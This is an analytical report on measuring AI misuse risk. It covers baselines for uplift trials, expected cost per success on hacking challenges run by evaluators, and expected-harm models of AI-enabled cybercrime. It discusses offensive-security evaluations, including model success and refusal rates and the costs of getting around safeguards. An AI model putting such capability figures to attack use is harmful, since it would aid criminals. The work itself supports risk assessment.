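Uplift depends on what the comparison group may use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines. With a pre-AI baseline, the group has only the technology available at a fixed date, such as 2023. With a post-AI baseline, the group can also use the most dangerous models already available, so the comparison measures only what the new model adds. People in the field call this addition marginal risk, although they also use the term for comparisons with a fixed date.

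With a post-AI baseline, many small steps can each look harmless. In this invented example, every new model raises people's success rate by a fifth over the one before:

| Tools available | Success rate | U against the previous model | U against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – |
| First model | 6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fifth model | 12% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Tenth model | 31% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

A developer that applied safeguards only at U ≥ 2 over existing tools would release all ten models without them. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer could also pass any such test by releasing models more often. Competition makes this worse, because if ten companies each add a little risk in the same month, together they add ten times as much.

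One argument for counting existing models is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally useful one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models with published weights, and holds that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, since catastrophes are too rare to supply good data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

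The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft follows this reasoning. It tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", and to assess the additional risk against that baseline.

Company policies often allow the same comparison. When Williams and colleagues reviewed thirteen safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft compared its models with available open-weight ones, and Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. OpenAI's framework lets it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective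 than the other developer's.

OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so a rival's release can't stop a model from crossing it. The rival's release can still affect which safeguards OpenAI then applies.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements reliably. A company would need to know what its competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish either even for their own models. Companies may also be wrong to assume that one more unsafe model adds no risk. More people may use it, or an attacker may combine it with a model with different strengths. A single careless developer could also lead many others to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues say that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

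*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline for judging a new one could let total risk grow exponentially, though it accepts that the comparison can be informative. It objects most strongly when developers publish weights and compare each release with their own previous one.

The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A comparison with current models estimates what one developer would prevent by holding back one model. Governments need a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. A trial could measure both by including one group with no AI, one with the best model already available and one with the new model. Developers could then cap the total increase over the fixed baseline, even if the new model added little to it.

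However, it is becoming difficult to run a comparison group without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that people in the comparison group can use commercial models at home. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 10% with it, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good model. That group's rate rises to 6.25%, and the measured U falls from 2 to 1.6. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they could lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit to cheating and their data can be excluded.

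### Slow trials, mild volunteers and missing experts

Critics object that trials are too slow to guide releases. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that designing a study, obtaining ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and concludes that this places a hard limit on the role of such studies in ongoing risk assessment. By the time a trial ends, the developer may have released a newer model. The model being tested can also change in that time. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests while the team was preparing its study.

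Developers can keep the model from changing during a trial by giving researchers a frozen version. They can only partly solve the problem that trials are slow. They can sensibly run trials periodically, use automated tests in between, and apply safeguards while a result is pending. They can then use the trial results to check the automated tests, and relax the safeguards if the uplift turns out to be small.

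Another objection is that volunteers may give up sooner than determined attackers and be worse at using AI. Paying volunteers for success helps with effort, and STREAM notes that incentives can change performance dramatically. Training helps with skill. One researcher in the interviews said that a complete novice with AI might show little uplift at first but succeed six months later. A trial with untrained volunteers therefore measures what people can do with the model now, while a developer deciding on a release needs to know what they will be able to do after years of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying training, tools and computing power within the study to find the conditions in which uplift becomes dangerous.

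The direction of the remaining error is less clear, because a determined attacker would do better than a volunteer both with and without the model. Motivation could therefore raise or lower the ratio of the two success rates. The success rate with the model is easier to interpret. If half of mildly interested volunteers complete a realistic task, determined attackers with similar skills will probably do at least as well.

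Researchers can also learn little from a study of novices about experts or organised groups, who need different kinds of help from a model. Separate trials for those groups would address this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests three profiles for attackers outside government: a lone person or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organised violent group with some money and possibly access to facilities. Researchers can recruit students for the first profile much more easily than specialists for the second.

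Studies of teams need even more people, because each team counts as one result. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 77 results in each condition, so a study with two conditions and teams of three needs 462 people. The RAND Corporation's early study of attack planning had 15 teams in total.

Averages are a poor guide to rare individuals even within one group. A trial with 50 randomly chosen volunteers has only about a 40% chance of including anyone from the most able 1% of the population it samples. Researchers can improve the odds by deliberately recruiting unusually capable people, and can then report their results separately.

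## The case for measuring the cost of a success

A trial can show how often people succeed with a model without showing whether they could afford to keep trying. If a model completes an attack in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, a success will cost $100 on average, which many criminals can afford. The example comes from *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular wants evaluators to report the expected cost per success (total cost divided by successes) along with the success rate.

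### Safes, ciphers and the effort of breaking them

Security engineers already rate many products by how much effort it takes to break them. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long they take to open, what resources that takes and what evidence it leaves. An American standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), classifies safes by which tools they resist and for how many minutes. A TL-15 safe must resist tools at its door and front face for 15 minutes, and a TXTL-60X6 safe must resist tools, torches and explosives at its door and body for 60 minutes.

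The testers are skilled and well equipped, so a burglar usually takes longer than the rated time. Blaze notes that some US government containers rated at zero minutes against forced entry may take an hour or more to open in the field. But better tools may appear after the test, so the rating isn't a guaranteed minimum.

Cryptographers add money to the calculation. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated what different attackers would need to find an encryption key by trying every possibility. These are some of their estimates for a 56-bit key, the length in a widely used American standard of the time:

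| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Time per key | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 38 years | $5,000 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 556 days | $5,000 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Programmable chips | 19 days | $5,000 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 hours | $38 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 12 seconds | $38 |

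This is close to a table of actor thresholds, made thirty years before anyone needed one for AI models. It also shows that a cost per success can be misleading by itself. The $38 assumes that the attacker keeps the custom chips busy for three years, but someone who wants a single key still has to pay for the whole machine.

Blaze and colleagues also planned for falling costs. They expected the computing power available for a given price to double every 18 months, and each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work. They considered 75 bits adequate in 1996, added about 14 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, and recommended at least 90. Evaluators of AI models could add a similar margin if they had a good estimate of how fast attacks are getting cheaper.

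In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) extended the idea from ciphers to whole computer systems. Schechter's "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Companies can estimate it by offering rewards. If someone sells a company a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it at that price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. If the company keeps the offer open and repairs every reported flaw until reports stop, it can claim that the cost is at least $5,000.

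A successful model evaluation provides an upper limit of the same kind. Anyone who can reproduce the evaluator's set-up can expect to succeed with the measured amount of money, skill, time and compute, or less. The evaluation can't provide a lower limit, because someone else may know a method that needs less.

Most attacks also have several steps and several possible routes. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) draws them as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top. When the attacker can choose between routes, the cost is that of the cheapest one, and when every step is necessary, the cost is the sum of the steps. In Schneier's invented example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because it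 is then cheaper to threaten the person than to bribe them.

The same arithmetic applies when a model makes one step of an attack cheaper. The total cost falls by at most the saving on that step, and it doesn't fall at all if a different route is still cheaper. The cost per success on one hacking task is therefore only one entry in the attack tree.

### From a success rate to a cost

The formula takes two lines to derive. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *N* the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker is back at the start. So

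N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1 / p

If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c* / *p*. This holds if every attempt has the same chance of success and earlier failures don't affect later attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for ordinary work such as solving mathematics problems.

Irregular applies it to a leading model's results on two of its own hacking challenges:

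| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The network challenge has more than twice the success rate of the encryption challenge, but a success on it costs over four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford the cost of a success.

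Failed runs account for nearly all of this money. A successful run cost only $2.87 on average in the encryption challenge and $7.15 in the network challenge, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue to the cut-off. Reporting only the cost of successful runs would understate the cost of a success by a factor of 78 in one challenge and 135 in the other. The cost of a success also depends on the cut-off, since an attacker who abandons hopeless runs earlier pays less for each failure.

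Measuring the cost of a success can reveal changes that a yes-or-no test misses. If a new model can do only what the old one did but costs a hundredth as much to run, an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, and many more people can afford it. A model can also become more capable without lowering the cost of a success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but its successes cost about the same or slightly more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had improved in both ways, solving more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success.

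### What the average hides

Few attackers would pay exactly the average. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in the encryption challenge rises with spending as follows:

| Runs | Total cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $38 | 16% |
| 41 | $156 | 50% |
| 59 | $225 | 64% |
| 135 | $514 | 90% |
| 269 | $1,025 | 99% |

An attacker who budgets for the average cost of $224 has more than a one-in-three chance of getting no successes. A 90% chance of at least one success costs more than twice as much. For the network challenge, a 90% chance takes 55 runs and about $2,210.

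The average cost can also make an attack look less accessible than it is. If a thousand people each had $38 to spend on the encryption challenge, about 158 of them would succeed, although none could afford the average cost. A regulator worried about large numbers of poorly funded attackers therefore needs to know the chance of success on a small budget, while one worried about a single determined group needs to know the cost of near-certain success. Evaluators can publish both figures at no extra expense because both come from the same runs.

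Both depend on an accurate success rate, which is hard to get when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its rates. One success in 24 runs, for example, would give a rate of about 4.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the cost per success could then be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000, so a single dollar figure would look more precise than it is.

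Real targets also differ. Suppose a model succeeds in 3.4% of attempts against half of all companies and never against the rest. Its average success rate is still 1.7%, and a criminal who spreads attempts across many companies still pays about $224 per success. But someone who needs to break into one particular company will either pay about $112 on average or never succeed, however much they spend.

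### What a run of failures rules out

When no attempt succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite, which is correct if the model can't do the task. But after 100 failures in a row, a success rate as high as about 3% is still plausible by the usual 95% standard. If each run costs $4, an attacker might then spend only about $133 per success, even though the evaluator spent $400 without getting one.

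After *n* straight failures, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/*n*. If each run costs *c*, the lowest plausible cost per success is therefore *c* ÷ (3/*n*), or a third of everything the evaluator has spent. This holds whatever a single run costs, as long as there are at least a few dozen runs. To show that an attack costs more than $1,000 per success, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 on runs that all fail. To show that it costs more than $1 million, the evaluator has to spend about $3 million.

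Irregular therefore asks evaluators who report a task as unsolved to state how much they spent before giving up, including on tools and on people who helped the model. It sees a big difference between a task still unsolved after $10,000 and one abandoned after $2. By the rule above, $10,000 of failures rules out costs below about $3,300. That would be reassuring about a teenager with pocket money, but we could conclude almost nothing from it about a criminal company.

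Irregular still treats zero successes as a likely sign that a model is below a capability threshold, and considers costs relevant only above it. The arithmetic supports a weaker reading, because a test with no successes can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that would succeed with more spending than anyone has yet tried. A developer trying to rule out a capability faces the same difficulty, but measuring cost at least lets the developer express the remaining uncertainty as a sum of money.

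### Comparing a model with hired help

Whether $965 is cheap depends partly on what the attacker would otherwise pay. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a classification of measures that relate performance to spending. An invented example shows how the main ones differ. Suppose a model and a human specialist attempt the same task on various budgets:

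| Budget | Model's success rate | Human's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| $2,000 | 56% | 50% |
| $3,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 65% | 90% |

METR's classification includes these four measures:

- **Score at fixed spending** is what the model achieves for a set sum. Here it is 50% for $1,000. Most evaluations report a result of this kind.
- **Spending at fixed score** is the least that the model needs to reach a chosen result. A 50% success rate costs $1,000.
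- **Human-relative cost** is what a human needs for that result divided by what the model needs. The human needs $2,000, so the ratio is 2.
- **Expenditure horizon** is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a human. Here it is $3,000, and anyone with more to spend on a single approach should hire the human.

Expected cost per success belongs with measures of spending at a fixed score, because it fixes the result at one success and estimates the money needed to reach it. It assumes that the attacker spends money by starting again after each failure. An attacker could instead let one attempt run for longer, and METR warns that the two ways of spending can give different curves.

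METR (2026) tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. The AI agents had horizons from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results.

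The expenditure horizon can't be measured once a model beats people at every budget, because the human and model curves never cross. A human-relative cost would still work, because it can keep rising as the model gets cheaper.

Erol and colleagues compare models with people in a way that suits misuse particularly well. Their "frontier cost-of-pass" is the lowest expected cost of getting a correct result from any available model or a qualified human. They value a new model by how much it lowers that cost. If an attacker could hire someone to do Irregular's network challenge for $600, a model that does it for $965 would not lower the attacker's cost, but a later model that does it for $400 would save $200. This measures uplift in dollars relative to the cheapest existing option.

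The price of hiring a human is harder to establish for crime than for mathematics. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, which is reasonable for exam questions. But a hired criminal may fail, cheat the client or turn out to be an undercover police officer, and some would-be attackers don't know anyone they could hire. For those attackers, the model may be the cheapest option even when it costs well above the going rate for a human.

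The frontier also shows why evaluators shouldn't judge affordability by token prices. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when a user could choose between a given model and a human expert. The expected cost was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, one of the cheapest models per token, and $2.03 with o3-mini, which cost more per token but reasoned better.

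### Costs missing from the figure

Most evaluations measure cost as what the developer charges for running the model. METR argues that the cost should include everything the task requires. In most runs of its own NanoGPT experiment, 70–90% of the cost went on computing for experiments rather than running the agent.

Labour can have a similar effect on an attack. Suppose someone whose time is worth $30 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking and resetting each run of the encryption challenge. That adds $5 to a run that cost $3.81, and raises the expected cost per success from $224 to $518. Counting labour is especially important when it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked. A hacker who gets into a system usually knows it, but someone with a hundred different answers to a scientific question may need a separate experiment to test each one.

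Preparation is a different kind of cost, because the attacker pays it once. If an attacker spends *F* on tools, research and failed approaches before the first run, then *k* successes cost

F + k × (c / p)

With $20,000 of preparation and $518 per success after that, a single success costs $20,518, while a hundred cost about $718 each. The security blog Chosen Plaintext (2015) explains why the average can still mislead a potential victim. In its example, attacking one target costs $1 million and attacking two costs $1.01 million, or $505,000 each. That average might make a company with $100,000 to steal feel safe, but an attacker who is already attacking another target can add the company for only $10,000. Schechter makes the same point in a footnote: a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100, but only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

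European certifiers of secure hardware score the work of devising an attack and the work of repeating it on another device, then add the two scores to rate the whole attack. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access, equipment and window of opportunity that an attack requires. The score for repetition assumes that a different person repeats the attack by following a script.

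The point system doesn't require a dollar value for an expert's month of work, although somebody still has to decide how many points it gets. Its separate score for repetition is more useful for AI evaluations, because if one skilled person builds good tools around a model and shares them, everyone else needs only the resources to repeat the attack. A novice can use an evaluator's set-up if it is public, but may be unable to reproduce it if it isn't. Irregular recognises both possibilities, and recommends a margin for attackers who have better tools than the evaluator.

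Safeguards are harder to put into dollars. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the protections against hacking that OpenAI applies to the public version, so its cost figures leave out any effort to get past them. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models through ordinary commercial access instead, on 39 hacking puzzles with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of 117 attempts for a total of $42.47, or 39 cents per success. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11 for a total of $1.55, or 14 cents per success. (Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 and $0.42, because they count three successful attempts as one solved puzzle.)

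The model that refused nine-tenths of the work therefore looks the cheapest for an attacker when measured by cost per success. One reason is that refusals cost almost nothing. If a model refused at random and refusals were free, an attacker would need more attempts but would pay no more per success, so the figure would not reflect the safeguard. A safeguard raises the cost per success only if refusals are consistent, or if repeated attempts have consequences such as a closed account.

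The other reason is that the 14 cents is an average over puzzles. Suppose a model always solves half the puzzles in a set and always fails the rest, at $1 per attempt. The average is $2 per success, but half the puzzles cost $1 to solve and the model can't solve the others at any price. An attacker with one task in mind faces the cost of that task, so evaluators should publish costs task by task, with the success and refusal rates beside them.

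### When a failed attempt can end the attack

So far a failure has cost the attacker only money. Against a well-defended system, it may also alert the defenders. Suppose that each attempt on the encryption challenge succeeds 1.7% of the time, as before, and that defenders detect 5% of the failures and shut the attacker out. The chance that success comes before detection is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.983 × 0.05) ≈ 26%

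where *d* is the share of failures that defenders detect. An unlimited budget doesn't improve these odds. The attack lasts about 15 attempts on average and costs about $58, and three times out of four it ends in detection. If the model became ten times cheaper, the attacker would save some money and still fail three times out of four. Doubling the success rate of each attempt would raise the chance to 41%, and a model that succeeded half the time would get in first 95% of the time.

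Expected cost per success doesn't reflect any of this. An average of $58 for a 26% chance still works out at about $224 per success, the same as when nobody was watching. An evaluator can correct the figure by adding a cost for each detection. There are about 2.9 detections for every success, so if the attacker could start again after each one for $10,000, the expected cost per success would be about $29,000. This correction works for a criminal who loses rented servers, but not for a spy agency that has one chance at a target or for anyone who expects to go to prison.

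Irregular limits its case for the measure in much the same way. It considers expected cost most relevant to attackers outside government who have limited resources and attack many systems at once. They need only occasional success, and they can often try again because a failed hack may leave the target unchanged. They face few consequences because it is hard to identify who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from a great deal of harmless traffic. The main barrier for these attackers may well be the cost of another attempt.

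A few hundred dollars is no barrier to a state that wants to enter one sensitive system unnoticed. Irregular accepts that such an attacker may care more about a very high chance of success within a few attempts. If the test environment has working defences, evaluators can measure this with the same runs by reporting the success rate within the first three or five attempts and how often defenders would have noticed the failures.

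Measuring the cost of a success suits physical attacks least. A failed laboratory experiment can take months and use up materials that are hard to replace, and each purchase could make someone suspicious. The attacker therefore gets few attempts, and the fee for running a model is a small part of the cost of each.

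## The case for estimating expected harm

A cheap attack may do little damage overall because few people attempt it, most attempts fail or each success does little harm. Supporters of the fourth view therefore count a lower cost only if it leads to more attempts, and extra skill only if it makes more attempts succeed or each success more damaging. On this basis, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes that regulators decide how much risk is tolerable and companies work out which capability thresholds and safeguards keep them below that level. Regulators would not prescribe particular safeguards, so companies would have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

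### Attempts, success and damage

For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E = N × P × h

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average damage from a success. Adding up all types of attack gives the total. The effect of AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Here is an invented example with one type of attack:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
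|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 6% | $200,000 | $18 million |

Of the $8 million rise, $5 million comes from the 500 extra attempts, counted at the old success rate. Another $2 million comes from the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often. The last $1 million comes from the two changes together, since the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. A defender who stopped all the extra attempts would therefore prevent $6 million of harm, and one who restored the old success rate would prevent $3 million.

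Giving each factor a single share of the rise requires dividing that last million between them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do this with logarithms in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by a factor of 1.2, which multiply to 1.8. Attempts therefore account for log 1.5 ÷ log 1.8, or 69% of the rise, and the success rate accounts for 31%.

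The formula has no separate term for the cost of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the approach that Murray and colleagues apply, accounts for cost in the number of attempts. It argues that a probability always has a clear definition, while a cost requires someone to convert time, knowledge and money into one unit, though it acknowledges that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift. The formula does account for detection, which expected cost per success leaves out. The risk of being caught lowers *P* regardless of what an attempt costs, so cheaper models add harm only if they lead to more attempts.

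An average can hide the worst outcomes. Fifty successful attempts that each do $200,000 of damage and a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $10 million, but a government would probably prepare for them differently. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Murray and colleagues accept that their method may underestimate such losses, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount.

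### Scenarios, tiers and stages

The method comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a nuclear disaster by breaking the disaster into smaller failures and giving each a probability.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The available categories allow 560 combinations in hacking, too many to model, so Murray and colleagues chose nine that were common or realistic and in which they expected AI to help.

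They sorted attackers with a RAND Corporation scale of operational capacity (OC), which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000. OC3 is a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading state-level institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Unlike an actor threshold, a tier specifies the attackers' resources first, and the analyst then estimates how much harm people with those resources would cause.

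The next step is to break each attack into stages. The chance of completing the whole attack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the ones before it. In the scenario of an OC3 group using ransomware against small companies, the seven uncertain stages have chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 90%, 85% and 80%. No stage is worse than a coin toss, but the product is only 8.4%.

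This arithmetic shows where help from a model would matter most. Raising the 50% stage to 75% raises the overall chance to 12.5%, while raising the 90% stage to 100% raises it only to 9.3%. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't estimate AI's effect on stages with a starting chance of 85% or more.

An attacker who can try several routes through a stage is more likely to get through it than one who has to choose a single route. If two independent routes each work 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

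Modellers then estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident reports, police data and security companies' figures. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Experts check the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a small test in which the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

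### From benchmark scores to probabilities

No one has data on how a model's benchmark score changes the chance that an attacker completes a stage, so the method relies on structured expert judgement. Modellers pick a benchmark related to the stage and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then choose a task and ask experts to estimate an attacker's chance of completing the stage with a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks gives a curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this for a single probability and called the result preliminary.

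Murray and colleagues extended it to whole scenarios with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They followed the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert works alone to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value falls in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately, and the modellers combine the results.

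The procedure is slow. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, over weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only the scenario of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented security experts.

On the one scenario that the model and the human experts both estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the rise in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI starting value, apparently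 because they had ignored that value.

Monte Carlo simulation can estimate how uncertain the total is. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a plausible value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range for the total. The range is much wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that attempts, success rate and damage could each be three times higher or lower than the best guess. The total could then be about seven times higher or lower if the errors are independent, but 27 times if all three go in the same direction. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time helps preserve links between the errors, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

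With the models of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage) was consistently the main cause of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the no-AI estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

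Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 leading models solved about 93%. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between leading models.

### A dollar estimate for hacking

Anterola and colleagues used the formula to estimate the annual harm from making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available. They assume that cybercrime would cost $500 billion a year without AI. That figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources: a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, each scaled up to the whole world, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes the cost of defence but leaves out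 stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report.

They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, adapted from RAND's scale. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI then adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the added ones succeed, for another $19.2 billion. Adding up the types of attack in each tier gives these estimates:

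| Tier | Types of attack | Harm without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (low skill, high volume) | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 17% |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 12% |
| AT4 | Newly found flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
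| AT5 (states) | Critical infrastructure, national-scale intrusions | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

Anterola and colleagues attribute almost three-quarters of the added harm to the two lowest tiers, whose attacks need little skill. This share reflects their assumptions rather than data. They chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the dominance of the low tiers as a modelling choice.

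The total also counts only the attempts that AI adds, so it leaves out the extra harm from existing attackers succeeding more often. In the invented example above, that would omit $2 million of the $8 million rise. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers matched the new attackers' success rates, the estimate would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

Accounting for defenders' use of AI, which the estimate sets to zero, would instead lower the total. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

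Surprisingly, most of the estimated $67.9 billion doesn't depend on how well the model does on the TLO cyber range. The 60% success rate for AT3 comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on that range. With GPT-5.5's two in ten, the total falls to $55.9 billion, and with no successes it is still $49.9 billion. The choice of baseline matters more, because the model adds $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI, but only $12 billion if attackers already have a model like GPT-5.5.

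### How the form of release changes the estimate

The same model can do more or less harm depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm in each tier by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers. The factor is 2 for published weights, because anyone can copy the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. When only vetted customers have access, the factor ranges from 0.001 for the lowest tier to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate users.

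| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Near zero | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these sums with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe under California's SB 53. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to get below that threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and their total is mostly many small crimes over a year.

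The result for public access is fairly robust. Even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is $13.6 billion. The result for vetted customers is fragile, because the added harm would pass $1 billion if exposure were just over three times the assumed level. No one has measured how often criminals get through customer checks or take over approved accounts, and Anterola and colleagues call their exposure factors "uncited author priors". They treat the low figure for vetted customers as a target for auditors to test.

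### Which inputs are measured

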